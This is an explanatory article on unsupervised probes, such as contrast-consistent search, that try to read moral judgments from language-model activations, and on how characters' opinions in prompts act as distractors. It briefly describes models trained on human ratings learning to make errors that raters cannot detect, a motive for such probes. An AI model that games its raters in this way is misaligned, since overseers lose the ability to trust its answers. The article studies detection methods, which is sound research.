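# Characters' opinions as distractors for unsupervised moral probes in language models

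## What is an unsupervised moral probe?

An unsupervised moral probe is a small classifier that sorts moral statements into right and wrong, using the numbers a language model computes while processing them. Researchers fit the classifier without labels that mark which statements are right. The probe does not change the language model.

Probes of this kind come from work on factual questions, where they were meant to recover what a model has learned to be true, even when its output is false. Later experiments found that when the prompt mentions a character with an opinion about the question, the probe often detects the character's opinion instead of the answer. Moral writing is full of characters, narrators, authors and audiences with views about right and wrong, so a moral probe would have many chances to fail in the same way. The seriousness of this risk depends on how the probe works.

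### From a statement to a pair of scores

The best-known unsupervised method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS first turns each item into a contrast pair, two texts that ask the same question but give opposite answers. For the statement "It is wrong to read a friend's diary", the two texts are "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary? Yes" and "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary? No". If the question has an answer, one text is true and the other is false, and nobody needs to know which is which to build the pair.

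The model then splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. Burns and colleagues kept only the activation of the last token, which here is the "Yes" or the "No". In a model that processes text from left to right, only this token's activation can reflect both the question and the proposed answer.

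A linear probe turns the activation into a score. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation for the text $x$, $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that sends large negative sums close to 0, a sum of zero to 0.5, and large positive sums close to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction an activation lies. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for using such a simple probe, which is that a more complex probe may learn the distinction itself, whereas a linear probe can only use information that is already explicit in the activations.

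Finding the weights is routine when the examples are labelled. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, used 4,000 matched pairs of first-person actions, one acceptable and one unacceptable. One pair contrasts truthfully telling a supervisor that you are too sick to work with lying about being sick to get out of a shift. Ordinary logistic regression on the labelled actions gives a supervised moral probe. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes for six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, each trained to separate sentences on its theme from neutral ones. Probes like these may also be called moral, but they can detect only that a sentence is about loyalty, for example, and not whether the act was right.

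An unsupervised probe has to find $\theta$ and $b$ from the contrast pairs alone.

### Taking out the "Yes" and the "No"

The most obvious difference between the two texts in a pair is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". This difference has to be dealt with first, because a probe that detected the word "Yes" would give confident, opposite scores to the two texts in every pair while answering "Yes" to every question.

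Burns and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the two groups separately. They averaged the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracted that average from each of them, then did the same for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

The plus sign marks the "Yes" text of question $i$, the minus sign marks the "No" text, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two group averages. They also rescaled the activations, a step they considered less essential.

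As a toy example, suppose each activation had only two entries. The first is 5 for "Yes" texts and −5 for "No" texts, and the second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Suppose also that there are only two questions, the one about the diary, where we assume "Yes" is true, and "Is it wrong to return a lost wallet?", where we assume "No" is true. The "Yes" texts have activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), which average to (5, 0). Subtracting this average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The "No" texts have activations (−5, −1) and (−5, 1), which average to (−5, 0), and subtracting that average leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1). The activations now differ only by whether the text is true.

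This works only if the set includes both questions whose answer is "Yes" and questions whose answer is "No". If "Is it wrong to steal from a friend?" replaced the wallet question, both "Yes" texts would have the activation (5, 1). Their average would also be (5, 1), so subtracting it would leave only zeros. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists imbalanced training sets among the conditions that CCS was not designed for. A list of questions about whether misdeeds are wrong would be imbalanced, because nearly every answer would be "Yes", and balancing it would require some idea of the answers.

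Normalisation removes only the group averages, so any other property that varies from question to question stays in the data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the implicit assumption that, once the answer wording is gone, the most salient difference left within the pairs is the knowledge one is looking for. A feature is more salient when it shows more strongly in the activations.

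### The CCS loss

CCS now searches for weights that make the two scores in each pair behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. It does so by minimising a loss, a number that is small when the scores have the desired form. Write $p^+$ for the score of the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the score of the "No" text. The loss for one pair is

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

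The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of "it is wrong" and "it is not wrong" should. The second, the confidence term, is small when at least one score is close to 0. The full loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs.

| Scores for "Yes" and "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
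| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Good scores on the diary question would be 0.9 and 0.1. They add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0, and the confidence term is the square of the smaller score, $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are just as consistent but favor neither answer, and the confidence term rises to $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Both terms are needed because the probe could minimize the consistency term alone by scoring everything 0.5, or the confidence term alone by scoring everything 0.

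The confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1, so a probe forced to give a constant score does best at 0.4, where the loss is $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$, instead of at 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, saw no reason to want this downward bias and used a symmetric version that rewards closeness to 0 and 1 equally.

To answer a question after training, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the average is 0.9. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that this rule simplifies. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$, and since the sigmoid always rises, that happens exactly when

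$$\theta \cdot \left(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\right) > 0$$

The constant $b$ drops out, along with everything the two activations share, so CCS classifies each pair only by the difference between its two activations.

Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the scores as probabilities. On one set of yes-no questions, they probed two parts of the question-answering model UnifiedQA. Probing the part with the more confident scores gave an accuracy of 52.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. The other part's scores clustered around 0.5, but its accuracy was 97.8 per cent. So a moral probe's score of 0.95 for the diary question does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that reading the diary is wrong.

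### Two simpler methods

If only the differences matter, one can apply principal component analysis (PCA) to them directly. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Each question contributes one point, the difference between its two normalised activations. In the toy case, the diary question gives (0, 2) and the wallet question gives (0, −2), so the points spread along the second entry, which encodes truth. The method then sorts questions by which side of zero they fall on along that direction.

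The other method, k-means, groups the same points into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Neither method has a consistency or confidence term, yet both perform about as well as CCS. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, the PCA variant 70.1 per cent and a supervised probe 83.7 per cent. In a smaller comparison by Fry and colleagues, PCA scored 73.1 per cent, CCS 71.1 per cent and probes with random weights 63.9 per cent. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS works because of the contrast pairs and that the exact loss matters little. If so, all of these methods find whatever differs most strongly within the pairs after normalisation,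 and whether that is truth has to be tested.

### Which end means "wrong"?

The first two rows of the table have the same loss. CCS therefore rates a probe that scores the diary question 0.9 and 0.1 as highly as one that scores it 0.1 and 0.9, although they give opposite answers about whether reading the diary is wrong. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns one probe into the other. PCA and k-means have the same limitation. PCA produces a line and k-means produces two clusters, but neither method identifies which end of the line or which cluster corresponds to "wrong".

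In practice, researchers use labels to decide which end of a probe's output means "true". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy for both assignments and reported the higher one. A probe that gets 30 per cent right under one assignment gets 70 per cent under the other, so no reported accuracy can fall below 50 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call this step truth-disambiguation. Canavan and colleagues choose the end that better ranks true items above false ones.

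Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to choose which cluster is the true one without labels. Suppose "It is wrong to read a friend's diary" and "It is wrong to return a lost wallet" fall in different clusters. Then one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The cluster that contains this joint statement is the false one. This method requires the model to handle such conjunctions properly, and Burns and colleagues did not use it for their own results.

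An unsupervised direction can classify scenarios fairly well with the help of a few labels, as a study of a task close to moral judgment shows. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used scenarios from the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, where the task is to tell which of two scenarios is more pleasant. They ran PCA on the activations for single scenarios, without "Yes" and "No" endings, and used labels only to choose which end of the first component meant "more pleasant" and to set a cut-off. For OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002, that one component gave 73.9 per cent accuracy. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6 per cent after training on all the labelled examples.

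Freire and colleagues caution that choosing a dataset's scenarios to isolate one concept is itself a kind of supervision, a point that applies well beyond their own work. Choosing the layer can be another. Canavan and colleagues, for instance, read activations from the layer where CCS did best on a set of maths problems, and identifying that layer requires labels. "Unsupervised" therefore describes how a method finds its direction, and some human judgment usually enters elsewhere.

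### Why do without labels?

Burns and colleagues worried about relying on human labels. A model trained to imitate people will reproduce their errors. A model trained to produce text that people rate highly may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect, and this problem gets worse as the questions become too hard for the raters to judge. A method that looks for truth inside the model without using human ratings would avoid both problems.

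Without labels, the difficulty is knowing what to look for. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" proposes using rules of logic that truth obeys, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, because "few other features" inside a model would obey them too. Changing an answer from "Yes" to "No" must reverse the text's truth, but it need not reverse features such as length or topic. If hardly anything else in the activations follows these rules, a direction that does probably represents truth.

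The early results were encouraging. CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate on average, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also tested it with absurd answers placed in front of the questions, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. But a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the absurd prefix may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The claim about "few other features" was a conjecture, which Farquhar and colleagues later weakened by proving that arbitrary features of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

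Label-free methods are, if anything, more attractive for moral questions. Most people now think that earlier majorities were badly wrong about slavery, and a classifier trained on their labels would have learned the mistake. Today's labels may also contain mistakes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) give a more practical reason, which is that trustworthy labels are hard to construct because there are many moral frameworks and biases are pervasive. They used internal coherence maximization instead of CCS. This method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh (2025) applied CCS to matched harmful and safe sentences in 16 models.

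Moving from facts to morals stretches the method, however. Burns and colleagues restricted CCS to questions with a well-defined answer and left questions without one to future work. Canavan and colleagues treat one kind of value judgment, normative political claims, as questions that a model cannot answer decisively, and they want a good method to give such claims middling scores.

### What a moral probe might be reporting

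Even if a probe sorts moral statements well by the standard of some dataset, its direction could stand for several things. The diary question could appear in a story in which a character called Maya insists that friends should have no secrets and that reading a diary is fine.

One possibility is that the probe detects moral correctness, meaning whether reading the diary is in fact wrong. This is the counterpart of detecting truth in the factual case, and it is what would make the probe valuable. It is possible only if there is a fact about whether the act is wrong, which some philosophers deny, and if the model represents that fact.

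The probe might instead track general approval, meaning whether most people would approve of the act. Most would condemn it, so the answer is again "wrong". Many reference labels also record general approval. The people who wrote and ranked the ETHICS scenarios that Freire and colleagues used were told to take the perspective of a typical person from the US. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of prompting models on moral questions, models judge one dataset by what is acceptable under mainstream social norms. High accuracy on such labels is evidence that a model's activations carry information about common attitudes, but much weaker evidence of anything beyond those attitudes.

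Or the probe might track one opinion holder's view, here Maya's, and put the diary question on the "not wrong" side. The opinion holder doesn't have to be a named character, because a narrator's tone and a text's evident audience also convey views.

A probe that tracks Maya's view is the easiest to detect, because an experimenter can change what Maya thinks and leave the rest of the story alone. Correctness and general approval are much harder to distinguish. They agree on everyday items such as the diary, so a probe for either would get the same score. They differ only where the majority is mistaken, and there the reference labels are mistaken too. If five of 100 statements had wrong labels for this reason, a probe that tracked approval perfectly would score 100 per cent, and one that tracked correctness perfectly would score 95. The approval probe would score higher because of those five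 items, which are the kind where a probe without human labels would be most useful.

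## Why does an opinion pass the same consistency test as truth?

The CCS loss requires only that a probe's score reverse when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". A probe that tracks truth meets this requirement. Suppose a character called Alice thinks it is fine to read a friend's diary. When asked whether it is wrong, she rejects "Yes" and accepts "No", so a probe that tracks her agreement also meets the requirement. Farquhar and colleagues proved the much broader result that any yes/no feature of the questions can meet it perfectly.

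### Theorem 1: every yes/no feature has a perfect probe

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could assign 1 when "Yes" is the correct answer, when Alice would answer "Yes", or when the question has an even number of letters. Theorem 1 states that the probe with scores

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

has the lowest possible CCS loss, and that its answer to each question $q_i$ is $h(q_i)$.

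To prove this, we only need to put the scores into the loss. Writing $h$ for $h(q_i)$, the consistency term is

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$$

and the confidence term is

$$\min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

because $h$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is 0. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so a total of zero is the minimum. The probe's answer is the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$. Both equal $h$, so the average does too.

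The proof does not depend on what $h$ means. There are $2^4 = 16$ ways to assign 0 or 1 to four questions and $2^{100}$ ways for a hundred, and each assignment has its own zero-loss probe. Burns and colleagues had conjectured that few features inside a model would behave like truth. Theorem 1 alone doesn't refute that, since models don't represent most of these assignments, but it does show that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth.

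### A moral example

Suppose we want a probe for the four statements below, and Alice disagrees with the reference label on one of them. The last two columns give two probes' scores for the "Yes" text and the "No" text.

| Statement | Reference label | Alice's view | Label probe | Alice probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to read a friend's diary | Yes | No | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| It is wrong to return a lost wallet | No | No | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 |
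| It is wrong to blame a colleague for your own mistake | Yes | Yes | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| It is wrong to give up your seat to someone on crutches | No | No | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 |

The scores are 0.99 and 0.01 because a sigmoid never reaches 1 or 0. For both probes, the two scores in every row add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0. The smaller score is always 0.01, so the confidence term is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Both probes therefore have a loss of 0.0001 per statement, and the CCS loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

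The Alice probe matches the reference labels on three out of four statements, or 75 per cent, slightly above the 71.2 per cent that CCS averaged in its original tests. A researcher who saw only this accuracy might conclude that the probe tracks morality with some errors, when in fact it matches Alice's view on every statement.

### Theorem 2: turning one probe into another

Training doesn't produce probes with perfect scores, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers imperfect ones. By Theorem 2, for any probe and any other set of answers to the same questions, such as Alice's, there is a probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss as the first.

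The construction uses the exclusive-or, written $\oplus$. For yes/no values, $a \oplus b$ is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to scores between 0 and 1:

$$a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

If $b$ is 0, this leaves $a$ unchanged. If $b$ is 1, it turns $a$ into $1 - a$. The new probe is

$$p'(x) = p(x) \oplus \left[f(q) \oplus g(q)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 where the old answer and the desired answer differ, and 0 where they agree. The new probe therefore keeps both scores on every question where the old probe agrees with Alice, and replaces each score with 1 minus that score where it disagrees. Applying this to the label probe in the table changes only the diary scores, from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.99, which gives the Alice probe.

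The loss stays the same even when the two scores don't add up to exactly 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, add up to 1.1, and after the flip they become 0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 0.9. Both sums miss 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term is 0.01 both times. The original confidence term would change from $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so Farquhar and colleagues use their symmetric version here, which squares the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$. A flip only rearranges these four numbers, so their minimum is 0.1 before and after. The flip also turns the average used to answer the question into one minus itself, which reverses the answer unless the average was exactly 0.5.

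### Can a linear probe express these features?

The two theorems prove that such probes exist, but they don't show whether a weighted sum of activations can produce the required scores, or whether training would find the weights.

On the training questions alone, restricting the probe to a weighted sum rules out few patterns of answers. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 adjustable weights. With a few hundred contrast pairs, that is usually enough to fit any pattern that includes at least one "Yes" and one "No". But a probe fitted to a meaningless pattern would do no better than chance on new questions. It can match Alice's view on those only if the model has encoded her view in a usable form.

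To track Alice's opinion, the probe has to detect whether the final "Yes" or "No" matches her view. A direction that encodes only "Alice thinks it is wrong" is not enough, because her view is the same in both texts of a pair and drops out when CCS compares them. A weighted sum of the answer and the view cannot detect the match either. Suppose each is coded as +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", with weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $c$. The sum should be positive in the two matching cases, $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$, which add up to $2c$. It should be negative in the two mismatching cases, $a-b+c$ and $-a+b+c$, which also add up to $2c$. So $2c$ would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore track Alice's view only if the model has already computed the match and stored it along its own direction.

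A text is true when its final word matches the correct answer, just as it agrees with a character when that word matches the character's opinion. Both properties therefore pass the consistency test, and which one a probe finds depends on which matches the model computes. Subtracting the averages of the "Yes" and "No" texts removes information about which answer word was used, but not about whether that word matches the correct answer or the opinion.

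Models store many such combinations, including some with no evident use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post from January 2024, describes an experiment whose author expected the opposite result. The author took statements about where cities are, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. The author then used labels to train linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". The probes were perfect or nearly perfect. They still worked after the author subtracted separate averages from the statements with and without "not", the same operation that CCS uses on its "Yes" and "No" texts.

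A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, combining Alice's name with the sentiment of product reviews, got at most 75 per cent accuracy on the combination and over 90 per cent on each feature alone. Some combinations are evidently represented much more weakly than others. All of these probes used labels, so the results show only that the directions exist, not that an unsupervised method would select them over everything else in the activations.

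### Salience and starting values decide

CCS starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss. If many directions have a low loss, the result can depend on the starting point. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using one layer of Llama-2-7b. Accuracy ranged from 86 to 88 per cent on movie reviews, but from 49 to 90 per cent on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, even though the SNLI runs all used the same activations and loss.

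Probes with similar accuracy may have different directions. Roger (2023) reports in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that, on most datasets, more than 20 mutually perpendicular linear probes were about as accurate as the one CCS found. Fry and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Probes from repeated CCS runs had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another but only 0.17 with the direction PCA found, although PCA was slightly more accurate.

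The other influence is salience, which enters through the confidence term. Schouten and Bloem found that this term does much more than stop the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Over five datasets where CCS worked well, its accuracy averaged 95.6 per cent. The average was 93.8 per cent without the consistency term, but only 65.4 per cent without the confidence term. Changing the training so that the probe could no longer score everything 0.5 did not make up the loss. Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that confident scores require large sums, which are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore steers the probe towards whatever is most prominent.

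This fits with the success of PCA, which has no explicit consistency term. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with pointing out that PCA on contrast pairs was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in the original CCS experiments. They also found that, in every combination of model and dataset, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. For example, two methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time and have unrelated errors would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ per cent of questions.

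Farquhar and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the consistency condition does little. It is weaker evidence than the removal of the term, because two quite different methods could both fail on the same hard questions. PCA is also less indifferent to consistency than it looks. Write $A$ and $B$ for the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. PCA maximises the variance of their difference, and Schouten and Bloem, crediting Belrose and colleagues, break this down as

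$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

The first two terms are large when the texts spread widely, which is similar to what the confidence term rewards. The last term adds to the total when $A$ and $B$ move in opposite directions, which the consistency term also rewards. PCA may match CCS partly because it rewards the same two properties in different proportions.

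When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, PCA failed on three datasets where CCS did well. On statements about cities, for example, PCA scored 51 per cent and CCS 98 per cent. The activations still encoded truth, since PCA's second direction classified the same statements with 97 per cent accuracy. The first direction probably failed because the activations varied a great deal along it without reversing cleanly within pairs. Requiring consistency can therefore screen out some prominent features, but not Alice's view, which reverses within every pair just as truth does.

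An unplanned distractor of this sort turned up in COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem searched it for the most consistent direction, using a variant of CCS that needs no random start. That direction separated unpleasant events, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious. It was almost no help in predicting which event was more plausible, while the next most consistent direction classified plausibility with 70 per cent accuracy. In a moral dataset, it would be even harder to notice that a direction tracked sentiment, because the wrong act is often also the unpleasant one.

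### Would more logic help?

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that coherence alone can never single out truth. If $\Pr$ is any probability function, $x$ any sentence and $P$ any property of sentences, then

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". If $P$ is "commonly believed", the first probability is that $x$ is true and commonly believed, and the second is that $x$ is false or not commonly believed. Exactly one of these must hold, so the two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann add that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

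They also found probes with a low loss and no useful accuracy. They trained CCS on factual sentences and their negations, using three late layers of LLaMA 30b. The losses were between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only between 50 and 57 per cent. In two of the layers, the probes had learned which sentences contained a negation, with average scores such as 0.97 for sentences without one and 0.04 for sentences with one. Normalisation is meant to prevent this by subtracting averages, but that reliably stops only a linear probe from using a feature, and these probes were small neural networks.

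For some features, a probe can satisfy the formula only by applying different tests to the two texts, and this matters for moral probes. Suppose it is true, but not commonly believed, that eating meat is wrong. A probe that scored each text by whether *that text* is true and commonly believed would give both texts a 0, since "Yes" is unpopular and "No" is false. The scores would add up to 0 and the consistency term would be 1, the worst possible value. To satisfy the formula, the probe must score "No" by whether "Yes" is false *or* unpopular, which is an odd thing for a model to represent. By contrast, a probe for "Alice accepts this text" can apply the same test to both texts, and the scores add up to 1 whenever she accepts exactly one of them.

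### Why opinions fit so well, and where they don't

Most people don't accept both a claim and its negation, so their opinions already have the structure that CCS searches for. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a problem for future methods too, since a person's beliefs will also tend to satisfy whatever further consistency rules researchers add.

Representing characters' opinions also helps a model predict text. To continue a sentence such as "Asked whether it was wrong, Alice said", a model needs information about which answer Alice would accept. A linear probe relies on the same match between an answer and Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models trained on the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. In the discussion of exclusive-ors, commenters who expected most arbitrary combinations to be faint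 also thought it natural for a model to track "true according to Alice".

Real moral opinions are less clear-cut than Alice's. People can be undecided, or feel that a lie to a dying friend was both wrong and the right thing to do. A probe that tracked an undecided character's opinion might score both answers 0.5, giving a loss of 0.25. If this happened on five of 100 statements and the rest had a loss of 0.0001, the average loss would be about 0.013. A probe for moral correctness could in principle do better if the model represented a clear answer where the character had none. But the advantage would be small, since Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe with a loss of 0.013 had accuracy near chance.

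Groups can be inconsistent in another way. Suppose one of three friends believes both that Tom lied and that lying is always wrong, another believes only that he lied, and the third believes only that lying is always wrong. A majority accepts each claim, but only one friend accepts both. The majority view therefore passes the consistency test for a single claim and its negation, but fails when the two claims are joined with "and".

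A person's answers can also depend on the wording. Someone might agree one day that "It is wrong to read a friend's diary" and another day that "It is not wrong to read a friend's diary". The CCS loss misses this contradiction because it compares "Yes" and "No" only within one wording. To catch it, Sadiekh proposes a contradiction index, which multiplies the "Yes" scores of the two opposed statements, multiplies their "No" scores, and adds the results. If the "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is $0.85 \times 0.88 + 0.15 \times 0.12 \approx 0.77$, which indicates a strong contradiction. With "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14 and "No" scores of 0.08 and 0.86, it is about 0.20.

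A probe can have a low index and still track a bad opinion. If a probe consistently accepts harmful statements and rejects their negations, its index is as low as that of a probe that does the reverse. A character with a consistent prejudice would pass this test too.

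## What happened when a character's opinion was added to factual questions?

The theorems prove that a probe could track a character's opinion, but not that training produces such a probe. Burns and colleagues had some evidence that CCS finds something more general. They trained a probe on Amazon product reviews and applied it to quite different tasks. Its accuracy averaged 71.8 per cent, 0.6 points higher than when they trained a new probe for each task. Whatever the probe detected was therefore not specific to product reviews. But this test can't show what a probe will detect when the prompt also contains someone's opinion about the answer.

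Farquhar and colleagues deliberately put such views into the prompts. They started with a cruder distraction, a pair of irrelevant words, and moved towards prompts that a researcher might write without meaning to include one.

### How the experiments worked

Farquhar and colleagues used three models. Chinchilla-70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained only to predict text. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters and is one of the models Burns and colleagues had probed. T5-FLAN-XXL is T5-11B with extra training in following instructions, called instruction tuning.

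Each experiment compared a default prompt with a modified one. Farquhar and colleagues fitted CCS, PCA and k-means to the activations from both, with random-weight probes as a floor and logistic regression on the correct labels as a ceiling. They ran every method from 50 random starts and reported all the results, which shows how much the results depend on the starting point. Burns and colleagues had reported only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

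Farquhar and colleagues measured the ceiling's accuracy on the same examples they had used to fit it. A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any pattern, so the ceiling is less informative than it looks. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiments on smaller models and avoided this problem by keeping 30 per cent of the examples for testing.

In the first two experiments, Farquhar and colleagues assigned the distractor at random and scored each probe twice, once against the correct answers and once against the distractor. Because the distractor was random, a probe that tracked it perfectly would still agree with the correct answers on about half the questions. The second score is therefore needed to tell whether a probe with 50 per cent accuracy had learned the distractor or had learned nothing useful.

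### Two irrelevant words

The first task was to decide whether a film review from the website IMDb was positive or negative. Each prompt gave the review, followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is". One text in the contrast pair ended with "positive" and the other with "negative". For the modified prompts, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

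With the default prompts, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its 50 probes separated the two words perfectly.

The extra word is the same in both texts of a pair, so the probes must have detected how it combined with the answer. For example, a probe could give high scores to "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations.

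It is strange that such a useless combination is so prominent. In an interview with Filan (2024), Varma, one of the paper's authors, suggested that a model trained only to predict internet text is easily distracted by a stray word because, on the internet, more nonsense may follow. Varma expected instruction-tuned models to be harder to distract. The results for T5-FLAN-XXL fit that expectation, since the unsupervised methods could often still recover the correct answers, although some CCS probes tracked the words.

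The methods found the extra word instead of the correct answer on some datasets, but not all. In DBpedia, a dataset of short texts about things such as companies, animals and films, the task was to choose which of two topics fitted a text. PCA and k-means still found the correct answer from Chinchilla's activations, because it was more prominent there than the extra word. CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the extra word.

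Burns and colleagues ran CCS several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Varma told Filan that, as far as Varma could recall, the probes with lower loss were the ones that tracked "Banana" and "Shed". If so, selecting by loss would have favored the bad probes. Some probes tracked neither the words nor the sentiment, and Varma's team couldn't work out what those probes had detected, even after looking through the examples each had grouped together.

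This first result also appeared in smaller models. On Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports an average accuracy on sentiment of 53 per cent for CCS and 51 per cent for PCA, against 94 per cent for a supervised probe. A linear probe could still read the sentiment from the activations, but the unsupervised methods did not find it.

In a discussion post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody would add "Banana" to a real dataset. They say that real datasets can contain unnoticed patterns, such as questions that all happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

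### An expert who is right half the time

In the second experiment, the prompt opens by describing a character, Alice, as an expert at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and adds that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. The review comes next, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". Farquhar and colleagues chose between these at random, so Alice is right only about half the time. The prompt then asks "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is positive" in one text of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

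On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the reviews. The CCS probes had split into two groups with the random words, but here they did not. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations along the three main directions found by PCA, the largest gap separated the reviews that Alice called positive from those she called negative. Within each group, a smaller gap separated the reviews that really were positive from the negative ones, so the model still represented the sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

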